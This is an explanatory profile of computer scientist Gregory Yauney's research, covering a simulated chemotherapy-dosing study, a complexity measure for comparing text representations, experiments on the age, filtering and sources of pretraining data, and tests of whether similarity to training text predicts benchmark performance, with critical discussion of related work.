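# Gregory Yauney: research on language model training data and evaluation

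## From the MIT Media Lab to Cornell, 2017 to 2022

Gregory Yauney is a computer scientist who works on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He studies how a model's training text affects it and how reliable models' test scores are. He did his doctoral work at Cornell University with David Mimno. His latest confirmed position is as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Southern California (USC), where Swabha Swayamdipta's DILL Lab welcomed him in September 2024. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) still listed USC as his affiliation. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, April 2026) listed affiliations for his three coauthors but none for him, so he may have moved since. His public record consists of research papers. His homepage lists papers and posters, but no talks, interviews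 or posts on AI safety, alignment or governance.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large collection of text. Finetuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. C4 and the Pile are public collections of pretraining text. C4 consists of English web pages from the Common Crawl web archive, cleaned with simple rules. The Pile is more varied, with 800 GB of text from 22 sources, including web pages, books, code and research papers.

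A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to score and compare models. MMLU-Pro, which Yauney uses in his later work, has about 12,000 questions. A benchmark score means little unless you know what score guessing would get. On a test with two equally common answers, guessing gets about 50%, so a model that scores 52% may have learned nothing.

### Chemotherapy in simulation

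Yauney's first papers were about medical uses of machine learning rather than language. He worked on them at the MIT Media Lab with Pratik Shah, a principal investigator there. Yauney's page on dblp, the main computer science bibliography, lists five conference papers that the two wrote together between 2017 and 2019, on subjects such as the digital staining of prostate biopsy images and the link between oral disease and general health.

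In the best known of the five, *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing Regimen*, Yauney and Shah (2018) had a program learn by trial and error when to treat 50 simulated brain-tumour patients. At each step the program gave or withheld a dose, and a published model of tumour growth supplied the tumour's new diameter. The program's reward was the shrinkage since the last step minus a penalty proportional to the dose, with a larger reward at the end for the shrinkage over the whole trial. When doses carried no penalty, the program did as well as schedules designed by human experts.

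MIT News' *Artificial intelligence model “learns” from patient data* (2018) reported that the program cut nearly all doses to a quarter or a half while shrinking tumours just as much. But in the paper's tests of the drug temozolomide, with a fixed dose and a separate schedule for each patient, tumours shrank by an average of 61% under the expert schedule, 52% under the program with a small dose penalty and 36% with a large one. The gap was smaller for a three-drug combination, at 21% under the expert schedule and 19% under the program with a large penalty. Yauney and Shah also tested the learned schedules on the same 50 simulated patients used to train the program, although MIT News described 50 new ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about other simulated patients, and weaker still about real ones.

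### Words, pictures and readers

At Cornell, Yauney turned to research on text. Mimno works in the university's Department of Information Science, according to Frontiers' profile of him, and has long been interested in historical writing. According to an early biography, Journal of Digital Humanities' *David Mimno*, he worked for a time at the Perseus Project, a digital library of cultural heritage, and was chief maintainer of MALLET, a machine learning toolkit. Yauney had similar interests. In a contributor's note from his doctoral years, Modernism/modernity's *Gregory Yauney*, he lists machine learning theory and digital humanities (the use of computation to study literature, history and art).

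Yauney, Hessel and Mimno (2020), in *Domain-Specific Lexical Grounding in Noisy Visual-Textual Documents*, tried to link words to pictures in documents that had no labels matching the two. They tested on real estate listings, where the task is difficult because words like "kitchen" and "bedroom" tend to appear together. A simple clustering method beat object detectors and image taggers. It also captured how a word's meaning varies between collections, matching "granite" with countertops in the listings and with rocky landscapes in Wikipedia.

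In the humanities, he and Mimno presented a poster in 2020 that used network analysis to find shifts in the history of modern architecture. A larger project, with Maria Antoniak, Mimno and three others, appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Analytics* in 2024. They compared the lending records of Shakespeare and Company, a library in interwar Paris, with the activity of present-day readers on Goodreads. According to their abstract in *Modernism/modernity*, they measured which works had risen or fallen in popularity, which books the same people tended to read, and how the whole network of shared reading had changed.

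### How well a representation fits a task

In *Comparing Text Representations*, the most technical paper of the Cornell years, Yauney and Mimno (2021) wanted to know why pretraining makes some hard tasks easy. Before a program can sort texts into classes, it has to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a representation. The oldest kind is the bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. Pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa produce a different kind, called an embedding, whose numbers are computed inside the model and depend on each word's context. The usual way to compare two representations is to train a classifier on each and see which is more accurate. But accuracy varies with the training settings and the random starting point, and it doesn't show why one representation works better.

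Yauney and Mimno instead used a measure from learning theory called data-dependent complexity, or DDC. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in proofs about an idealised neural network with two very wide layers. When DDC is low, the network learns quickly and the theory guarantees fewer errors on new examples. This network is far simpler than any current language model, so the proofs don't carry over to BERT. Yauney and Mimno therefore applied DDC to the representations that large models produce, not to the models themselves. The two-layer network then stands in for the small classifier that people commonly put on top of an embedding.

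The calculation starts from how similar the documents are to one another. Write $x_i$ for the list of numbers that represents document $i$, scaled to length one. The similarity of documents $i$ and $j$ is

$$H_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top x_j\,(\pi - \arccos(x_i^\top x_j))}{2\pi}$$

Two identical documents get 1/2, and two documents with no words in common get 0 under a bag of words. For $n$ documents these similarities fill an $n$-by-$n$ table, $H$. Each document also has one of two labels, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and $y$ is the list of all the labels. Then

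$$\mathrm{DDC} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{k}\frac{(q_k^\top y)^2}{\lambda_k}}$$

In the right-hand form, each $q_k$ is a pattern in the data (an eigenvector of $H$), and $\lambda_k$ is the strength of that pattern (its eigenvalue). Each term divides the part of the labelling that follows pattern $k$ by the pattern's strength, so the sum is larger when the labels depend more on weak patterns.

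Suppose a sample has only two documents, with a similarity of 0.4, close to the maximum. DDC is about 1.5 if they have the same label and about 4.5 if they have opposite labels, because a classifier would then have to separate two nearly identical documents. In real data, Yauney and Mimno found a sample in which two documents had identical word counts but different labels, and that pair alone raised DDC for the whole sample from just under 3.0 to 4.2. They removed duplicates from then on, though they consider the sensitivity useful in a diagnostic tool.

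### Why the real labels need random ones beside them

Raw DDC values are misleading when compared across different representations. The clearest case is MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its creators designed it to defeat methods that look only at which words occur. DDC for MNLI was 2.8 with a bag of words and 15.9 with embeddings from a pretrained model. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that pretraining made the task much harder. But a simple network did little better than 50% from word counts and reached 67.1% accuracy from the embeddings of RoBERTa-large.

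In the pretrained embeddings, the strongest 100 patterns accounted for 98.4% of the variance, and the thousands that remained had tiny eigenvalues. Almost any labelling, sensible or not, puts some weight on these faint patterns, and dividing by their eigenvalues inflates DDC. The raw figure therefore depends on both the shape of the representation and its fit to the labels.

To separate them, Yauney and Mimno gave the same documents random labels and computed DDC again, from a few hundred to several thousand times. They measured how far the DDC of the real labels fell below the random average, both as a ratio and in standard deviations of the random values. The idea comes from Rademacher complexity, a learning theory measure of how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels.

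One random labelling would not have done. For MNLI with a bag of words, nearly 30% of the random labellings had a lower DDC than the real one, so a researcher who drew only one could have come away with either answer. Yauney and Mimno also worked out how many draws are enough. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability $1-\delta$, it suffices to take

$$m \ge \frac{\Delta^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

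random labellings, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the largest and smallest values that DDC can take on that dataset.

They first tried the method on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, where they could guess the right answer beforehand. Posts about bicycles and posts about computer science theory use different words, and the DDC of the true labels was 375 standard deviations below the average for random labels. For computer science and computer science theory, which are harder to tell apart, it was 98 below. They then relabelled the same posts by the time of day people wrote them, which should be unrelated to their content. Those labels did worse than chance, with a higher DDC than every random labelling in the sample. Yauney and Mimno guess that the morning and afternoon posts happened to be unusually well balanced in content.

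### What pretraining adds

On MNLI, DDC did not distinguish the real labels from random ones when the text was represented with word counts or with GloVe, an older kind of embedding that gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context. It did with pretrained embeddings. With BERT, the real labels had about 80% of the DDC of random ones, a gap of 71 standard deviations because DDC varies so little across random labelings.

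Yauney and Mimno report that pretrained representations separated real from random labels 72 times more than word counts did. The separation for word counts is close to zero, so this ratio is bound to be large and not very stable. A more convincing result is that, for the pretrained embeddings, none of the random labellings they drew had a lower DDC than the real labels.

BERT and RoBERTa-large were nearly equal on MNLI when their DDCs were compared with those for random labels. Raw DDC alone would make BERT look like the better representation, because its value was much lower.

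Finetuning had a larger effect than the choice of model. Yauney and Mimno finetuned RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of each of three datasets and measured only examples outside that tenth. The gap between real and random labels more than doubled compared with pretraining alone, and accuracy on MNLI rose to 96.6%. A model finetuned on one inference dataset also fitted the others better than a model that was only pretrained. The benefit transferred more readily between MNLI and SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, than to or from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences.

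Whether one sentence follows from another should not depend on particular words, but a bag of words separated real labels from random ones by 43 standard deviations on SNLI and by nearly 10 on QNLI. A classifier could therefore get part of the answer from the wording alone, without any inference. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues had exposed this flaw in 2018 by training classifiers. Yauney and Mimno found it again without training any, which is good evidence that their method measures something real.

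With this method, a poor fit before finetuning does not prove that a model cannot do the task. On WNLI, a small hand-made challenge set with 631 usable examples, pretrained embeddings fit the labels no better than word counts did, but a finetuned RoBERTa had already scored 91.3%. Yauney and Mimno attribute that score to finetuning, which changes the representation itself, and to the capacity of the classifier on top.

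The published method also handles only two classes of equal size, and Yauney and Mimno had not tested it on unbalanced ones. It isn't quick either. For 20,000 documents, the similarity table and its eigenvectors took about two hours and the random labellings took most of another hour, while finetuning RoBERTa-large on a tenth of MNLI took about 100 minutes on different hardware. But the method's result doesn't depend on how well somebody tuned a classifier.

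Yauney's habit of comparing results with chance starts here. He returned to it from 2024 on, asking what score guessing would get on a benchmark and whether carefully chosen test questions work better than randomly chosen ones.

The calculation in the 2021 paper used existing pretrained models but not the text they were trained on. Yauney studied that text next, with new collaborators. He and Mimno worked with Emily Reif of Google Research on a 2023 study of whether tasks that resemble the pretraining text are easier for a model. Yauney was also second of eleven authors, after Shayne Longpre of MIT, on a much larger project for which the team pretrained 28 models.

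## Training data's age, filters and sources, 2023 to 2024

Language model developers must choose which text to collect, which to discard and when to stop collecting. In 2023 they rarely published their reasons for these choices, and few had measured the effects. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured these effects by pretraining models from scratch on different versions of the same collections. Longpre led the project and Yauney led the evaluation and analysis of the quality and toxicity filters, both as student researchers at Google. The paper appeared in 2024 at NAACL, a major conference on language processing, and Yauney's homepage lists an Outstanding Paper Award for it.

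In each experiment, the team changed one property of C4 or the Pile, pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the result, and usually finetuned it on a task. They then compared its score with that of a model pretrained on the unfiltered data. The finetuning and test data stayed the same, so any systematic difference had to come from pretraining. All the models trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so filtering reduced the variety of the text without shortening the training.

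The team pretrained 28 models this way, which they believed was the largest published study of its kind. Repeating the runs was too expensive, so they could not measure how much two models trained on the same data would differ by chance, and many of the differences they report are only one or two percent.

### Old text and new tests

To study the effect of the data's age, the team built versions of C4 from web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a model on each. They used five tasks with dated examples, such as identifying which outlet published a news article or working out someone's political affiliation from their tweets. They finetuned each model separately on examples from each period and tested it on examples from every year.

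A one-year mismatch between finetuning and test data lowered performance by 2.84 points on average, compared with 0.41 points for a one-year mismatch between pretraining and test data. The pretraining effect is small for one year, but developers often keep a pretrained model for several years, and at this rate a nine-year gap would lower performance by nearly four points.

Finetuning on examples from the same period as the test data did not remove the loss. Longpre and colleagues accounted for finetuning in the 0.41 figure by comparing only models with the same finetuning period and test year. For example, they finetuned all four models on news articles from 2010 and tested them on other articles from that year. The models pretrained on the 2013 and 2016 versions of C4 identified the outlet about 94% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the model pretrained on the 2022 version.

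The experiments don't establish why this happens. A plausible explanation is that finetuning teaches the task but covers only a fraction of the names, events and turns of phrase that a model learns in pretraining. The results for much smaller models, with 20 million parameters, are consistent with this explanation. These models lost only 0.08 points a year on average, and the team suggests that they may be too small to retain such subtle traces of a period.

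The average is better supported than any single comparison. The yearly loss ranged from 0.23 points on two of the tasks to 0.73 on news summaries, and individual scores vary irregularly. On news articles from 2016, for example, the model with the 2019 text did worse than the one with the 2022 text, even though 2019 is closer to 2016.

Performance fell more steeply when the test was newer than the pretraining text, but newer models also did worse on old tests. The result of comparing an old model with a new one therefore depends partly on the test's date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for more recent web collections and finds that performance falls smoothly as the gap in time grows. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers publish how their pretraining text is distributed over time, so that users can anticipate the problem.

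### Quality and toxicity filters

The quality filter came from Google's PaLM and GLaM models. It is a simple classifier that uses the words in a document to score how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality). The toxicity filter used Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments that people had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. It scores each document from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). For each filter, the team tried several thresholds, removing every document that scored above them. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the documents with the best scores.

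Yauney and his coauthors tested the models on question answering, toxicity identification and toxic generation. For question answering, they finetuned each model on one dataset, Natural Questions, and tested it on many others. For toxicity identification, which means recognising toxic text written by others, they finetuned and tested each model on three collections of labelled examples. For toxic generation, they gave the pretrained model the start of a text without any finetuning, had it write dozens of continuations and used Perspective to count the toxic ones.

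The C4 results below are percentage changes from the model trained on the full dataset. For toxic generation, a negative change is an improvement.

| Filter | Data kept | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Quality | 84% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| Quality | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Quality | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
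| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Toxicity | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Toxicity | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

The strictest toxicity filter halved toxic generation but also made the model worse at recognising toxic text, since it had fewer examples to learn from. This matters if the model is to help moderate a forum. The quality filter increased toxic generation and improved recognition, except that its mildest version left recognition unchanged.

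Part of the reason may be that text can be both high-quality and toxic. In the Pile, books score high on both, since they contain well-edited sentences along with strong language and sex scenes. A filter that favours text resembling books could easily favour some toxic text too. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse quality filter also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score doesn't capture enough about a document to predict the effect of removing it.

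They recommend the inverse toxicity filter for anyone who mainly wants a model to identify toxic text, and report that it gave the best identification on every dataset. It was the best of the toxicity filters, but the strictest quality filter did at least as well, with raw scores within 0.1 points on three of the four tests and 0.9 points higher on the fourth.

Some of these differences are probably noise. The paper reports the toxicity and quality results in separate tables, with different scores for the model trained on the full C4 dataset. On one identification test, this unfiltered model scores 91.2 in one table and 93.1 in the other. On a test of toxic generation about gender, race and religion, its rate is 3.9% in one and 3.4% in the other. If the quality filters are compared with the toxicity table's baseline, the rise in toxic generation shrinks from between 7% and 11% to between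 about 3% and 6%. The fall under toxicity filtering is much too large to be explained by a discrepancy of this size.

The test of generated text has a different weakness, because the team used Perspective both to filter the training documents and to score the models' output. A model trained without text that Perspective flags should write less of it, whether or not a human reader would call it toxic. The team acknowledge that Perspective labels some neutral text as toxic and that its scores can change as Jigsaw updates it. The identification tests are less affected because they come with their own labels.

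Filtering also shrinks the dataset, and the team note that this alone might explain why toxicity filtering hurt question answering. But three of the filters left similar amounts of C4, between 73% and 76%, and question answering rose by 1.2% with the quality filter, fell by 2.0% with the toxicity filter and fell by 3.1% with the inverse quality filter. So the effect depends on what a filter removes as well as how much. This doesn't prove that toxic language itself is useful for answering questions. The documents in C4 with high toxicity scores were about two and a half times as long as average and tended to score higher for quality, so the toxicity filter also removed a lot of long, well-written text.

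A better control would remove the same amount of non-toxic text at random. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes such a control on a much smaller corpus. Removing the toxic sentences, about 3% of the total, reduced the model's bias and slightly lowered its performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered performance equally but reduced bias less. In that small corpus, at least, performance fell because the model had less training text, and bias fell because less of that text was toxic.

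### Where the text comes from

In the last set of experiments, the team sorted the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups and pretrained a series of models, each leaving out one group. They again finetuned the models on Natural Questions and tested them on 27 question-answering datasets.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile removed | Question answering | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −2.1 |
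| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −6.2 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −1.4 | −5.2 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Legal | 9% | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | +4.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Academic | 13% | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Social (chat logs, emails, subtitles) | 1% | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Size may explain the effect of removing Common Crawl, the largest group, but it doesn't explain the other results. Books make up 7% of the Pile, and removing them lowered scores by 2.7%, while removing code and mathematics, which make up 19%, had almost no effect. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to variety, since web pages and books cover many subjects. Removing Common Crawl even lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9%, while removing the academic papers raised them by 2.2%. Scores on biomedical questions, however, fell by 5.8% without PubMed,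 more than they fell without Common Crawl.

The team recommends including as many sources as possible because the best models used all or nearly all of the data. In the table, however, the models without academic or social text had slightly higher averages than the model trained on everything. With one model per row, changes of 0.2% and 0.4% are too small to show that those sources do harm, but they also don't support the idea that every source helps. None of the 27 test datasets requires programming, so the table doesn't show that code is unnecessary for training a model to write code.

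Web text and books helped question answering most, but they also contributed to toxic generation. Removing Common Crawl, OpenWeb or books reduced toxic generation, but also reduced models' ability to identify toxicity, by 1.3% to 1.9%. The filtering experiments showed the same trade-off.

### Whether the trade-off lasts after further training

Longpre and colleagues tested only English text. They could not say how well their results carry over to models used through prompts, without finetuning for a task, though they suspected a strong correlation. Models have also grown far beyond the study's 1.5 billion parameters. The main limitation of the toxicity results is that the team measured toxic generation straight after pretraining, while developers now train chatbots further to make them polite and safe. The team nevertheless advised developers to favour toxicity identification during pretraining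 and leave toxic generation for later methods to fix. This advice was reasonable in 2023, but the team had not tested it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with a billion parameters on a mix of C4 and posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the text. The amount of C4 stayed fixed, so no model did worse because it had less clean text. They trained each version twice.

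As expected, more 4chan data made the pretrained models more toxic and better at detecting toxicity. It also made it easier to reduce their toxicity afterward. The main method was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activity the opposite way as the model writes. On prompts from the ToxiGen dataset, the model trained with no 4chan data scored 41.4 out of 100 for toxicity, and the model trained with 10% scored 49.5. Weak steering lowered the first score to 36.3 and the second to 16.3. Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering against toxicity disturbs those concepts too, and that more examples make the representation of toxicity more distinct.

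Most chatbots become polite through methods other than steering, so the results for those methods matter more. With DPO, a common way to train a model on people's preferences between answers, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the model trained without 4chan data and 27.5 for the model trained on 10% 4chan data. With ordinary finetuning on example answers, the gap was much smaller, at 39.3 and 37.6. Steering worked less well once 4chan exceeded about 10% of the training text, and strong steering damaged the 10% model's ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's.

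Li and colleagues call this a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but that is too strong a claim for results from billion-parameter models and a single, extreme source of toxicity. The results do support the 2023 advice. In the earlier experiments, a developer had to give up some toxicity identification to get less toxic generation, but with suitable training after pretraining, a model can do well on both.

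### Dangerous knowledge is a different case

This argument does not apply to everything a developer might want to keep out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and made it hard to restore, even through 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

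The same team examined models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a project that filtered harmful web text and rewrote some of it with explanations of the harm. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by finetuning than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works better against knowledge than against propensities, because a model needs precise facts found in few documents to explain a laboratory technique, but needs no special facts to be rude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) both describe the evidence in similar terms, with filtering more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours such as toxicity.

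A model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject might not recognise questions about it, and so might fail to refuse them. This is a form of the identification problem from 2023. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested for it using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical words and phrases from the pretraining text, leaving the rest of each document in place, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models were only slightly worse at telling medical text from other text, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions. The model whose medical words had been removed entirely refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. A model trained with whole documents removed refused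 ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict Longpre and colleagues. Their models only had to detect words unlike those in their training data to spot a medical question, but toxic text is mostly made of ordinary words, so a model has to learn how people use them to hurt. The medical models also had trouble with finer distinctions, such as telling neurology from infectious disease.

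Developers still filter for offensive content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing not-safe-for-work text before pretraining and then doing separate safety training. To find out whether the filtering helps the safety training, a developer would have to train a model without the filtering, as Li and colleagues did at a small scale.

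## Whether training data that resembles a task makes it easier, 2023

Researchers often assume that a language model does better on tasks whose text resembles its pretraining text. The experiments that removed sources from the Pile gave this idea some support, since the model pretrained without biomedical papers did worse on biomedical questions. But researchers mostly used the idea to explain benchmark scores after the fact, without measuring the resemblance. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) called the assumption the similarity hypothesis and set out to measure the resemblance.

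They tested the idea on both whole tasks and single examples. If it holds for whole tasks, a model should score higher on tasks whose text is more like its pretraining collection. If it holds for single examples, the model should be right more often about the questions within a task that closely match some pretraining document. Comparing examples within a task is the fairer test, because whole tasks can differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the data.

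### Three kinds of similarity

Token-based measures compare how often words occur. Yauney and his coauthors counted the tokens, or pairs of neighbouring tokens, in a task and in samples of 100,000 pretraining documents. They compared the two sets of frequencies using KL-divergence. If $Q(w)$ is the share of one text made up of token $w$, and $P(w)$ is its share of the other, then

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_w Q(w)\,\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

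This is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they diverge.

Embedding-based measures are meant to compare meaning. The team used Sentence-T5, a model that turns each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts about similar things tend to have similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. For each test question, the team searched the entire pretraining collection, about 365 million documents for C4, for the closest document. They also averaged the similarity of the closest 1,000. A third embedding-based measure, MAUVE, scores how much two whole collections of embeddings overlap, without using individual matches.

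Model-based measures use perplexity, without examining the pretraining text. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. A model should be better at predicting text that resembles its training data. The team measured the perplexity of each question and, separately, of the correct answer given the question.

KL-divergence and MAUVE compare whole distributions, so they give one number per task. Cosine similarity and perplexity give a number for each example, which the team averaged to compare tasks.

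An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. Suppose a test question reads "All florps are quibs. Tam is a florp. Is Tam a quib?" and the pretraining text includes a logic textbook with many similar puzzles about Greeks and mortals. An embedding might place the question very near the textbook page, making it look familiar. But the question's perplexity would be high, making it look unfamiliar, because "florp" and "quib" appear nowhere in the pretraining text. Both results would be correct, but they wouldn't show whether the model can solve the puzzle.

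### Translated tasks

The team first tested a case where similarity should matter. They used Pythia-6.9B, a model pretrained on the mostly English Pile, without finetuning it or giving it worked examples. One task was to sort 1,000 Stack Exchange posts from the 2021 paper by subject, either bicycles or computer science theory. The team translated these posts into other languages with Google Translate. They also used XNLI, a natural language inference dataset available in many languages. Switching from English to another language keeps the task the same but makes the text less like the Pile.

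The English version of the Stack Exchange posts was closest to the Pile by KL-divergence and got the highest score. The versions in other languages were all much further from the Pile and scored lower. When the team translated only part of each example, performance tended to fall smoothly as the translated share rose.

This correlation is real but easy to obtain, because a model trained on little Greek will perform poorly on any task in Greek. It mainly separates English from all the other languages, and Yauney and colleagues note that KL-divergence can't rank the distant languages against each other.

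### Ordinary benchmarks

They then used BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult tasks, and kept around 15 of its multiple-choice tasks for the main comparison. Besides Pythia, they tested T5 v1.1 XL, pretrained only on C4, and Flan-T5 XL, a version of T5 trained further on more than 1,800 tasks. Because guessing scores higher on some tasks than others, they rescaled every score so that 0 meant chance performance and 100 meant a perfect score.

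The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the models' scores across tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure and the scores put the tasks in the same order, and −1 would mean that the orders were reversed. The second column gives the sign that the similarity hypothesis predicts.

| Measure | Predicted sign | Pythia, no worked examples | T5, no worked examples | Flan-T5, no worked examples | Flan-T5, two worked examples |
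|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-divergence of token pairs | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 | −0.64 |
| MAUVE | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Closest document | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Closest 1,000 documents | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| Perplexity of question | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.12 |
| Perplexity of correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

No correlation, including those for T5 with two worked examples, was statistically significant after the team corrected for making 30 comparisons. Most were close to zero, and the largest for Pythia had the wrong sign, with higher scores on tasks whose correct answers were less predictable for the model.

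The result was the same for individual examples. The BIG-bench Lite questions that Pythia answered correctly were no closer to any document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong, and the same was true of T5 and C4. The team also finetuned a T5 model on GLUE, an older and easier set of language tasks. Its accuracy on an example was unrelated to the example's similarity to either the pretraining text or the finetuning text.

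The measures didn't agree with one another either. MAUVE and closest-document similarity use the same embeddings, and both should rise with similarity, yet their correlation across the BIG-bench Lite tasks was −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but there is no sign that the two measure the same thing.

### How much a missing correlation proves

The study shows less than the paper's title might suggest. With so few tasks and so many comparisons, a correlation had to be stronger than roughly 0.7 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The −0.67 for Flan-T5 would have been significant if it had been the only test. It also came from the best of the three models, and a model needs to do well on some tasks and badly on others before similarity can explain the difference. Yauney and colleagues considered the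 text-based measures more promising if these correlations held up in a more targeted test.

The measures may also be poor. An embedding reduces a whole document to 768 numbers, which might not capture the one sentence a question depends on. Or similarity may matter less than people assume, because tasks differ in difficulty for other reasons. The team illustrated this by having Pythia sort the same Stack Exchange posts into morning and afternoon, as in the 2021 paper. The posts were about as similar to the Pile as before, but accuracy fell to chance. The benchmarks may also all have been so close to C4 and the Pile that the remaining differences didn't matter, or similarity may matter more for models above 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

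The team claim that similarity is unlikely to be the single most important factor in this setting, and they state that they have not disproved the hypothesis. The evidence supports their claim. It also undermines casual claims that a model failed a task because the task was unlike its training data. Anyone who says this should specify which measure of similarity they mean, since another measure may well give the opposite answer.

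### Using benchmarks to describe the Pile

Earlier in 2023, the same three researchers had used similarity more modestly, to describe what the Pile contains. The Pile is too large for anyone to read in full, and its source labels don't help much because one of them is Common Crawl, which contains almost anything. In a preliminary workshop paper, *Probing Heterogeneous Pretraining Datasets with Small Curated Datasets* (2023), Yauney, Reif and Mimno proposed describing the collection by its similarity to benchmark datasets, which are small, often assembled by hand and much more focused.

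Yauney and colleagues grouped the Pile's documents into clusters by similarity. Some clusters were easy to describe. In the examples on their poster, one cluster is about books and writers and another contains text in Greek, Polish and Spanish. A third has an advertisement for embroidery designs, a complaint about graphics card settings and a question about Google Maps, with no obvious common theme. The team then assigned each benchmark document to the nearest cluster and counted how many each cluster received from each dataset. If most of the benchmark documents assigned to a cluster come from one dataset, that dataset gives a rough idea of what the cluster contains.

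Many clusters received no benchmark documents, while others received documents from many datasets. Benchmarks that seem to cover different subjects can therefore be close together in the embedding space. The results didn't simply reproduce the Pile's source labels, because benchmark datasets spanned multiple labels.

The team concluded that even broad sets of benchmarks leave much of a model's training data untested. That warning is reasonable, though text in an empty cluster might still help a model learn grammar or general knowledge that is useful elsewhere. They left open whether developers could safely remove such text. The method also relies on embedding similarity, which they later found to be a poor guide to performance. That matters less here because they aimed to describe the text, not predict scores.

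### Changing the data instead of the task

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) replied most directly in *LMD3*, arguing that similarity can explain a good deal if it is measured the right way. They estimated how densely the training text clusters around each test question. When they added copies and paraphrases of 1,000 questions from the MMLU exam benchmark to a model's finetuning data, density reliably predicted which questions the model would get right.

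For ordinary pretraining text the effect was much weaker. They split the Pile into passages of about 50 words and tested Pythia-6.9B. The correct answers to MMLU questions had slightly lower perplexity where density was higher, but the questions themselves did not. When they estimated density from random passages instead of the nearest ones, the relationship reversed on text from the Pile. There is probably some effect, but the answer depends heavily on the measure used.

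Yauney and colleagues had suggested a stronger test, pretraining models on text chosen to be more or less similar to a particular task. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 500 models in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They embedded benchmark examples and a sample of web documents, ranked the documents by how close each was to any one example, and trained a simple classifier to extend the ranking to the whole collection. They then pretrained on the top tenth of the text. Models trained this way reached a given average score on ten benchmarks with 35% to 55% of the computing power needed by models trained with strong existing filters.

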